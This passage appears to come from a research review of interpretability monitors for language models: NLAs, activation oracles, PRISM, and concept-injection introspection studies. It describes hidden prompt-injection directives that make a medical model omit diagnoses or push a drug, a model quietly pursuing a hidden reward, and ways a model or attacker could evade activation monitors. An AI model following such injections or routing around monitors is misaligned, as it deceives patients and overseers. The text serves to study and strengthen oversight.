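A confabulation is a fluent description of an internal state that the activations do not support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this by having a language model split descriptions into claims and check each against the source text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. When one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a single description from an NLA that Lek and colleagues had trained gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

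These descriptions were still informative. A language model given only a description from one of the released NLAs could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The percentage of unsupported claims also somewhat overstates the problem, because a claim could count as unsupported if it correctly described something the model had inferred but the text did not state, although this does not explain the three invented names.

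More training does not seem to reduce false or unsupported claims by NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.96, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this is weak evidence that one causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during the training of NLAs for Claude models.

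Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA got the subject right but named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the reconstructor is a poor check on any single claim. They derived all these rules from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. An overseer would mostly want to use an NLA for claims about what the model was thinking, and it is unknown whether the same rules hold for those.

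### Text inversion and vague answers

A decoder can also answer correctly through text inversion, in which it reconstructs the words around an activation and answers from those words. Someone who already has the transcript learns nothing from such an answer. Activation oracles are prone to text inversion because more than half of their training is predicting nearby tokens.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on reasoning models not fine-tuned to hold a secret. They interrupted the models' reasoning and asked the oracle whether the model was uncertain, lacked information or was considering alternatives. About half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits most mathematics problems. Specific answers were often false. During a problem about arranging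 plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". During one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned eggs laid by hens.

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test in which text inversion could not help. One version of a puzzle gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area, which left the model confused. They took neutral phrases from the reasoning on the complete puzzle, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into the reasoning on the incomplete one. The words at the point of measurement were then identical, although only one puzzle lacked information. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly named what was missing. This is evidence that the oracle relied on the words, although a few neutral tokens may never have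 carried the difference.

Another test changed the mistake that led a model to reconsider its answer but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

Jakkli and colleagues' result on sycophancy, where a model adopts the answer its user prefers, is harder to interpret. The oracle distinguished sycophantic from ordinary reasoning with an AUROC of 0.60 at best, compared with 0.77 for a probe. However, they had only 20 prompts and tested the probe on its own training data, which inflates its score. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute the oracle's poor result to calibration, because oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On a similar task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers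 were right 50% of the time, but ranking the cases by the probability it gave to "yes" produced an AUROC of 0.83. Calibration explains the earlier result only if Jakkli and colleagues computed their AUROC from the final answers, since a tendency to answer "no" would not have lowered an AUROC computed from the probabilities. Either way, an overseer should use the probabilities rather than the yes-or-no answers.

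An oracle is also a language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, and the oracles answered at least as well without activations as with them. The oracles are fine-tuned versions of the same models and already contained the censored facts.

The oracles were good at detecting a vector that the experimenters had added. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the steering even when it was too weak for a language model to find any change in the text. They cite research suggesting that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may act much like adding a constant vector to its activations. If so, oracles may do well on secret-keeping models partly because fine-tuning leaves a signal that ordinary states lack.

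### The Jacobian lens

Oracles and NLAs depend on a trained writer, which can add details of its own. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, doesn't use one. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

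The lens produces a small set of words, so its output can't include an invented quotation, but the reader has to work out how the words are related. The lens also relies on an average over many contexts, which may be misleading in a particular one. It covers only part of what a model does. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the representations the lens identifies, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Grammar, fluent speech and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve these representations, so the lens would probably miss behaviour that relies on such automatic processing.

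### Recovering an agent's instructions

*PRISM* describes a decoder that lists the instructions an agent has been given, which could reveal instructions that came from a prompt injection. The decoder receives activations from the last 128 tokens of the agent's reply and none from the prompt. A learned conversion turns these activations into inputs for the agent's own model, which writes the list with a small set of extra weights added. Nobody has to ask the decoder a question, and it needs little extra memory because it shares most of its weights with the agent.

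Training starts with prompts whose instructions are known. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a language model acts as judge and compares each list with the true one:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of true instructions that the list recovers, and hallucination is the share of its entries that have no basis. If a prompt has four instructions and the decoder recovers three and invents one, coverage is 0.75, hallucination is 0.25, and the reward with no length penalty is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. Coverage has more weight because an auditor can check an invented entry but has no way to notice a missing one.

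On Qwen3.5-9B, the average reward was 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. The tests included ordinary requests, prompt injections and hidden objectives. Some of the advantage must come from training on the reward used in the test, which the earlier methods did not do. The average also combines omissions and inventions, which matter differently to an overseer. A reward of 0.754 could mean 80% coverage with 11.5% of entries invented, or 95% coverage with 49% invented.

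The true lists came from the prompts, so an overseer with the full prompt could read the same instructions there. A monitor would add more if it could identify which instructions the agent is actually following. The paper describes this as a later goal.

### Injected directives in medical models

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used released NLAs as monitors without training them further. They gave Gemma-3-27B hospital discharge letters or medical images, some of which contained a hidden directive. One directive made the model omit the patient's illness and write something reassuring, and the other made it recommend the drug nifedipine. The attackers' text was either a style guide that imposed a persona or an injection that used control tokens, the special markers that structure a model's input.

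The NLA then described the model's activations, and a second language model judged whether the descriptions showed signs of manipulation. This judge separately assessed the model's answers and never saw the input. The table gives the number of discharge-letter cases the judge flagged out of 50, including a repeat of the test on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Directive | Gemma, from descriptions | Gemma, from answers | Llama, from descriptions |
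|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the illness, persona | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| Omit the illness, control tokens | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| No directive, same task | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommend the drug, persona | 39 | 12 | 17 |
| Recommend the drug, control tokens | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| No directive, same task | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The descriptions revealed the omissions far better than the answers did. A reassuring answer gives little cause for suspicion, and two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions either. But the descriptions contained phrases such as "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout".

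The drug directive with control tokens was much harder to detect. All 50 of Gemma's answers recommended nifedipine, as directed, but the judge flagged only 7 of the 50 sets of descriptions. On Llama, the judge flagged 6, the same number as without any directive. The false-positive rates are also uncertain because there were so few harmless cases. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%, which would be far too high for a busy hospital.

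The comparison favours the descriptions because the judge could not see the input. The directive was in the discharge letter, so a judge who read the letter might have found it. Hauke and colleagues showed that activations can reveal a manipulation that the answer hides, but did not show that activations reveal more than the whole transcript does. Text inversion could explain some of the detections, although the descriptions came from activations at the answer's tokens and often mentioned the imposed behaviour.

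The same caution applies to their second experiment, on plainly unsafe medical requests. While the model was still processing the request, the descriptions included a safety concern that nobody had planted. But a decoder that recovered the unsafe words of the request might have produced the same concern.

### Attempts to repair the decoders

Bauer and colleagues tried to make oracles less vague by changing the questions in their training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained the oracle to predict text the model had written itself, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the software adds them.

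Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure progress, using tests designed to limit the benefit of text inversion. The full set of changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is guessing. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal and the gain in usability as substantial. The new oracles still hallucinated frequently, and they did not outperform simple probes even after further training on narrow tasks.

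Repeated sampling is an easy way to find the more reliable answers. On a secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. That might suit an auditor with time to look at many activations, but a monitor that gave no answer for the other four-fifths of cases would have a serious gap.

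Lek and colleagues changed how an NLA learns. They point out that the squared error rewards a description only for improving the reconstructor's single best guess, which a true statement may not do. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the best guess does not improve.

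An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose "right", so the verbalizer earns a reward for including it. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of confabulation. It doesn't eliminate confabulation, because the reward still doesn't depend on comparing the description with the source text.

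Dingeto's proposal leaves the decoder alone and changes the target model. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to the model during training and adds their errors to the usual training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The classifiers predict chosen content from the activations, such as which of 64 words occurred recently, and the weight w sets how much this prediction counts in training. The model therefore learns to keep that content in a form that a linear read-out can recover. Dingeto tested the result with newly trained probes, in case the model had learned to encode the content in a way that only the original classifiers could read.

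On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, these probes detected the chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.78 without RECAP. The model's ability to predict text did not measurably suffer with 64 chosen words, but it clearly got worse with 512. The descriptions also improved, but only 44% of the words stated in them were true, up from 6%.

The probes were better monitors than the descriptions and could also be used to check them. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the false word that changes the reconstruction score least. The score barely changed, so it could not be used to detect the false words. A probe on the RECAP model distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

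The RECAP model had no advantage on words other than the chosen ones, and the protection for the chosen words mostly disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. A developer also has to decide in advance what to keep readable, a limitation of probes that decoders were supposed to remove.

### What an activation stores and what the model uses

A decoder may accurately describe information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Researchers can test for this by patching, which means replacing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. When Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen content, a measure of the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003. The model hardly used the content at that point, even though probes could read it. Dingeto adds that a model could also route its computation around the part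 of its activations that a monitor reads.

A monitor such as the one in *PRISM* may therefore list an instruction that the agent has read but is ignoring. An overseer who treats the whole list as the agent's intentions would raise an alarm at every injection the agent had resisted.

Some decoded content affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had already planned its rhyme. They edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model no longer ended the second line with "rabbit" in about half of the attempts, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common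 endings.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the added vector just promoted a particular word. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector added.

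Each of these tests can show that the model uses one piece of content in one situation, and requires running the model again with an altered activation. A monitor that only reads descriptions can't determine whether the model uses the content they describe. It can also miss content that the model is using, as it did with the medical model that recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers.

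## Asking a model whether a concept has been planted in it

Probes and activation decoders use separate software to read a model's activations. Asking the model about its own states requires no labels or extra training, but the answer is hard to check. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so a model can give a plausible account of its states that doesn't depend on them at all. Concept injection offers a way to check the account, because the experimenters choose the state and therefore know the right answer.

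### The protocol

Lindsey's "all caps" vector came from two prompts that differed in one respect. For larger experiments, Lindsey used a simpler method. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and saved the activation at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then did the same for 100 other words and subtracted the average of their activations from the activation for "bread". Lindsey made 50 such vectors, from words such as "dust", "secrecy" and "xylophones".

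Injection is steering with this vector:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the model's own activation, v is the concept vector and α is the strength. The software adds αv to h at one layer, for every token from just before the question to the end of the reply.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The detection rate is the share of replies in which the model claims to notice something, and the identification rate is the share in which it also names the right concept. The false-positive rate comes from clean runs, which use the same prompt but no vector.

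Lindsey had another language model grade the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to have detected a planted concept and named that concept. It also could not name the concept before claiming to have detected it. If the concept was bread, a reply that opened with "Bread" failed, because the model could have read that word in its own reply and inferred that the concept had been planted.

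Detection is a more interesting score than naming. A model with a bread vector added to its activations tends to talk about bread whatever the question, so it is unsurprising if its answer mentions bread. But the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of injection, so it is harder to explain why the model would say "yes" when asked whether a concept has been injected. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrated on detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up co-written by Lindsey. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept.

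### Claude models

At the best combination of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. Each combination had 50 trials, so Opus 4.1's true rate could plausibly lie between about 11% and 33%. None of the released Claude models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect anything in 100 runs with no planted concept.

The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected the vector later than that, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising it as an injected thought, or recognised it only after writing the word. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much stronger injections made the replies incoherent. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for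 these had no discernible pattern.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a model might do in ordinary use. The researchers showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. If they had also added the bread vector to the activations for the earlier sentence, Claude was more likely to claim it had meant to say "bread", and it sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. So Claude's answer depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, as if it were comparing the word with an earlier plan.

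The best layer for this effect was slightly past the middle of the model, and the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, and that the experiments give no evidence of a general ability to inspect internal states. If so, a model's accuracy on one kind of self-report is not a reason to trust it on another.

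### A signal behind the answer "no"

In Lindsey's design, the vector is still active while the model writes its reply, so it can affect the wording directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They switched the vector off before asking the model about it. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through the key-value cache, where a transformer stores, for each earlier token, the vectors that attention will read later.

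They also measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of letting the model write, which reveals changes too small to notice in a sample of replies. With only a description of the experiment in the prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% in clean runs and 0.3% with a planted concept. The model would almost always have answered "no" in both cases.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt. The document explained how a transformer can carry information forward from its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With a planted concept, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while in clean runs it rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%.

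The model already contained information about whether a concept had been planted. The researchers found it with the logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The signal first appeared around layer 48 of 64, several layers after the last injection. With a planted concept, the probability of "yes" peaked near 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

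*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar result in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model coherently denied detecting anything, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in clean runs. A model's "no" is therefore poor evidence that no concept has been planted, and an overseer who can read the activations should not rely on asking the model.

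The results on other models don't support the idea that the model needed accurate information about itself. The table gives accuracy with the same description of the experiment, averaged over planted and clean runs, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

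For Llama, the document raised false positives to 97%. For Qwen2.5-72B, other documents also helped, including irrelevant ones. The best result on the 32B model, 84%, came from a page of meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that this question is easier, because a model could answer it by detecting that the concept was prominent, without detecting that anyone had planted it. Anyone using self-report as a monitor would have to search for a good wording for each model and test it on clean runs.

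Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested a state that matters more to an overseer than a concept such as bread: broad misalignment, which they produced by fine-tuning a version of the Qwen model. In one test, this version processed the opening exchange and the ordinary model answered the question. In another, they injected a vector for the difference between the two versions. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 0.8 points in the first test and 2.0 in the second. It rose by more, 11.9 and 16.6 points, on unrelated questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they don't count this as detection. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that success with single words may not carry over even to other planted states.

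### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues traced how a planted concept leads to a "yes" in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They used transcoders, which are trained to stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks and split each block's output into many features. A feature typically responds to one recognisable kind of text or content.

Some features in the later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, promote the answer "No". Many of them respond to text in or just before negative answers to questions, and they are most active when no concept has been planted. Adding a concept vector or its negative makes them less active. This reduction comes from hundreds of thousands of features called evidence carriers, which are in earlier layers, just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger, but only for vectors in certain directions.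 One of the carriers for "granite", for example, is a feature for geological terms.

A toy example shows how the two kinds of feature combine. Suppose a gate normally gives "No" 6 points, each active evidence carrier reduces that by 2, and "Yes" has 3 points from elsewhere. If a planted concept activates two carriers, "No" falls to 2 points and the model answers "Yes". If it activates only one, "No" still has 4 points, so the model answers "No" and misses the concept. In the real model, the main gate also tended to stay more active for concepts that the model failed to detect.

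Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they planted a concept but set the top gates back to their clean-run activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from a planted run into a clean one produced false detections in up to 25.1% of runs. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Switching off only a few had little effect, as expected if each contributes a small amount.

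Restoring the gates had much less effect on naming the concept. When the reply already began with a claim of detection, the share of correctly named concepts fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model seems to name the concept largely through a separate mechanism in later layers.

The ability to detect a planted concept appears during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of runs where nothing had been planted and in about the same share of runs where a concept had been, so its answers did not distinguish the two. Macar and colleagues also looked at OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published copies from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, did not produce the ability, but direct preference optimization, in which a model learns to favour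 the better of two answers, did. When they repeated this with their own training, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-positive rate after preference training and 13.5 points below it after training on the better answers alone.

The subject of the training data hardly mattered, and none of the data was about injected thoughts. Nobody knows what the mechanism normally does. Lindsey points out that it must have developed for some other purpose, since models never encounter concept injection in training.

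Post-training also seems to suppress some true reports. It teaches models to refuse certain requests and often to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which it both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Training specifically for detection can raise the rates further.

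### A push towards "yes"

These results may have little to do with detection, because the added vector disturbs the model and might simply make it say "yes" more often. Macar and colleagues cite tests by Godet on Mistral-22B in which steering raised the chance of "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

Lindsey had anticipated this and asked Claude 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not increase the number of "yes" answers. That helps, but a model knows with confidence that humans can't breathe underwater and may know nothing about its own activations, so injection could much more easily change its answer about them from "no" to "yes".

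Lederman and Mahowald used controls that more closely resemble the real question. With a concept vector active, they asked Qwen3-235B whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, it said yes as often as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those better settings, it still said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any control question. Part of the effect therefore remains with these controls, but a detection rate measured without closely matched control questions could mostly reflect a bias toward answering yes.

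Macar and colleagues looked for the bias in the vectors themselves. If detection depends only on how far a concept vector points along some "yes" direction, then a vector and its opposite can't both produce a "yes", because one must point the other way. For 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, they subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, in both orders, and injected each result. Both injections led the model to report a thought in 23.3% of the pairs.

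They also found the direction that best separated the average detected concept from the average missed one, and swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups. Detection of the well-detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead swapped everything except that component, it fell to 44.4%. That direction therefore explains a good part of the effect, and the rest of the vector matters about as much.

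This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but weaker evidence against a broader one. The gates appear to be features for negative answers in general, so almost any disturbance might weaken a default "no" where the model has little else to support it. That would explain why Qwen3-235B denied that humans breathe underwater but was less sure about the cow. It would also fit a result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, whose injections hardly affected the model's answers to questions with clear answers. Under some prompts, however, the injections affected its answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than its answers to the question about injection.

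The best way to meet this objection is to use a task in which "yes" is not a possible answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A push towards "yes" would not help it pick the right label out of ten. Zou and colleagues scored the first word of the answer by its probability, so they did not need a language model as judge.

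Qwen3-4B chose the right label in 54% of planted runs, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Random guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Random vectors of the same size produced results below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy. The models had located these concepts well in earlier tests, so the rates for arbitrary concepts would be lower. False alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's task, with the three models wrongly reporting a position in 11%, 37% and 12% of clean runs, respectively.

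Zou and colleagues traced these reports to attention heads, the parts of an attention block that select which earlier tokens to draw on. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When they redirected the later heads to a different word, the model most often reported that word instead. This resembles the split between detecting a concept and naming it in Gemma 3 27B. But Macar and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks mattered most in that model, and that removing whole attention layers had little effect. The tasks and methods differ, so both accounts may be right, though neither is yet a general explanation.

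### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect something but argue that they don't detect what it is. They planted 821 concepts. Averaged over injection strengths, Llama 3.1 405B did best with injections at layer 30, where it claimed detection in 31.7% of coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%. About three in five of its claims at that layer therefore came with a wrong or vague description. Neither Llama nor Qwen claimed detection when no concept was planted, but with only 50 such runs for Llama and 30 for Qwen, true false-positive rates of 6% and 10% would not be surprising.

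In Qwen3-235B, "apple" accounted for 74.8% of 4,733 wrong guesses at the planted concept. It was also the most common wrong guess in Llama, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the planted concept. A model with partial access to the concept ought to make related mistakes instead, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separate detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald put the planted word into the conversation beforehand by making the model acknowledge the instructions with "Bread." instead of "Ok." This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. In the second, they switched the vector off before the reply. Detection hardly changed, but the planted word appeared far less often when the injection was in the later half of the model. In the third, they measured how far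 into the reply the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones came later, after an average of as many as 43 words for one layer. On their account, the model first registers that something is odd, then guesses a default word unless the vector is still active and pushes it towards the right one.

The results from the smaller Qwen model look like a counterexample. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had planted. They had stopped adding the vector by then, and the model answered with a digit, so a tendency to say the concept's name could not have produced the answer. The answers, read through the logit lens, carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the planted concept, out of a possible 3.17. However, in a LessWrong post about the study, Pearson-Vogel (posting as vgel), Vaněk and colleagues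 report that they could not get the model to name the concept without the list.

Even with the list, a correct answer could be weak evidence that the model had detected the planted concept. Given the plain description of the experiment and the helpful document, the model chose "programming" almost every time that programming was the planted concept. But it also chose "programming" for so many other concepts that only about a quarter of its "programming" answers would have been right. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

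Lederman and Mahowald reply that such results show that the vector's effects persist in the model, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They found that prompts that improved detection in the 32B model also tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68, but the two larger models showed no significant correlation. On present evidence, the activations keep some information about which concept was planted, but the model's own report is an unreliable way to extract it. Lindsey's successes are not necessarily an exception, because the vector stayed active throughout Claude's replies and could have supplied the word.

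For monitoring, a model's self-report is therefore more useful for detecting that a concept has been planted than for identifying the concept. The model's claim to have detected something can be informative even when the description that follows is made up, and the description is the part an overseer would most want to believe.

### What the input can explain

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models are reporting on their internal states at all. They first challenge a different kind of experiment, in which researchers compute a label from a model's activations and ask the model to predict it. In one such study, Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences describing actions, some of them unethical, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the model's activations on it. After seeing a series of labelled sentences, the model could predict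 the labels of new ones. Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that it had access to its own activations.

But a label that comes from activations may still be predictable from the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In a second study, the labels measured how strongly a model held on to a fact that its prompt contradicted, such as the capital of France. For Llama-3-70B, a classifier that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", and nothing about the contradiction, predicted 50% of one set of labels correctly, compared with 46% for the model.

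Singh and colleagues also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its direction in the activations didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the text. The accuracy of the model's predictions then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This second control is less decisive, because a model might have access to the meaningful parts of its activations but not to an arbitrary direction. The input-only classifiers alone remove the reason for thinking that the models used anything other than the text, although they don't prove that the models used it.

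Concept injection avoids this problem, because the text is identical in planted and clean runs. Singh and colleagues agree that it establishes privileged access by design. But they object that in planted runs, someone has altered the activations and the model is also in an unusual state. A model that responds only to the unusual state would get the same score.

To separate the two, they added runs in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. In the standard version of the task, the model can answer only that there was an injection or that there wasn't. In this version, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair share of the injections and had few false positives on ordinary clean runs, but both also reported injections in the runs where only the prompt was unusual.

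Singh and colleagues then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one. They could not test Claude this way because they had no access to its activations.

Lindsey had already suggested that the mechanism might detect anomalies, perhaps only in certain directions, and the evidence carriers in Gemma seem to work in much the same way. The dispute is partly over whether to call this introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. They point out that a rule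 that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too long would also detect injections, and nobody would call that self-monitoring. They conclude only that these experiments can't establish the ability, not that models lack it.

An overseer can leave the definition open, but the prompt runs affect how to read the error rates. The near-zero false-positive rates in this literature come from runs in which nothing unusual happened. Real conversations include role-play, obsessive users, strange documents and prompt injections, and the two-way results suggest that some of these would produce the same report. Those reports are false alarms if the overseer wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model's activations. Some may be useful for noticing that a model is in an odd state, though reading the prompt might have been enough for that.

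The standard prompt also helps the model a great deal by explaining what an injection is and when to look for one. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of clean runs and 42% of planted ones. Only 2 of the 50 replies in planted runs suggested awareness of the concept. Macar and colleagues likewise found that a question with no mention of injection led to fewer detections and more false alarms in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B.

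## Training a model to detect planted concepts

Without special training, the best Claude model detected and named a planted concept in only about a fifth of trials. A few hours of fine-tuning can raise detection above 90% in much smaller models. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did this in *Steering Awareness* with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, none of which raised a false alarm on the clean controls. The meaning of these scores depends on the training tasks and how closely the test resembled them.

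### What the training examples contain

Each example pairs a question, such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?", with the right answer. In half of the examples about injections, the software adds a concept vector to the activation of the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The right answer then names the concept. The vectors come from the same kind of subtraction that Lindsey used, with 152 neutral words such as "table" and "bottle" as the baseline.

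A model trained only on these examples would learn to answer yes every time, so the other half include cases where the correct answer is no. In a quarter of all examples, the software adds one concept while the prompt suggests another ("I am injecting a thought about joy"), and the model has to name the one that was added. An eighth use a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, and an eighth use no vector. In both cases, the model should answer that there is no injected thought. Without the random vectors, the model could learn to report any disturbance to its activations.

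Including some multiple-choice questions, there were 6,828 examples. Fonseca Rivera and Africa mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to limit how much the model forgot. They trained small sets of added weights and kept the original weights frozen.

The models were trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The test concepts included abstract nouns such as "justice", specialised material such as SQL queries, and words from 13 languages. The training concepts also included abstract nouns, technical terms and foreign words. So although the paper calls the test sets out-of-distribution, the results show that the models can handle new concepts of mostly familiar kinds.

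### Detection on held-out concepts

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after | Named after |
|---|---|---|---|
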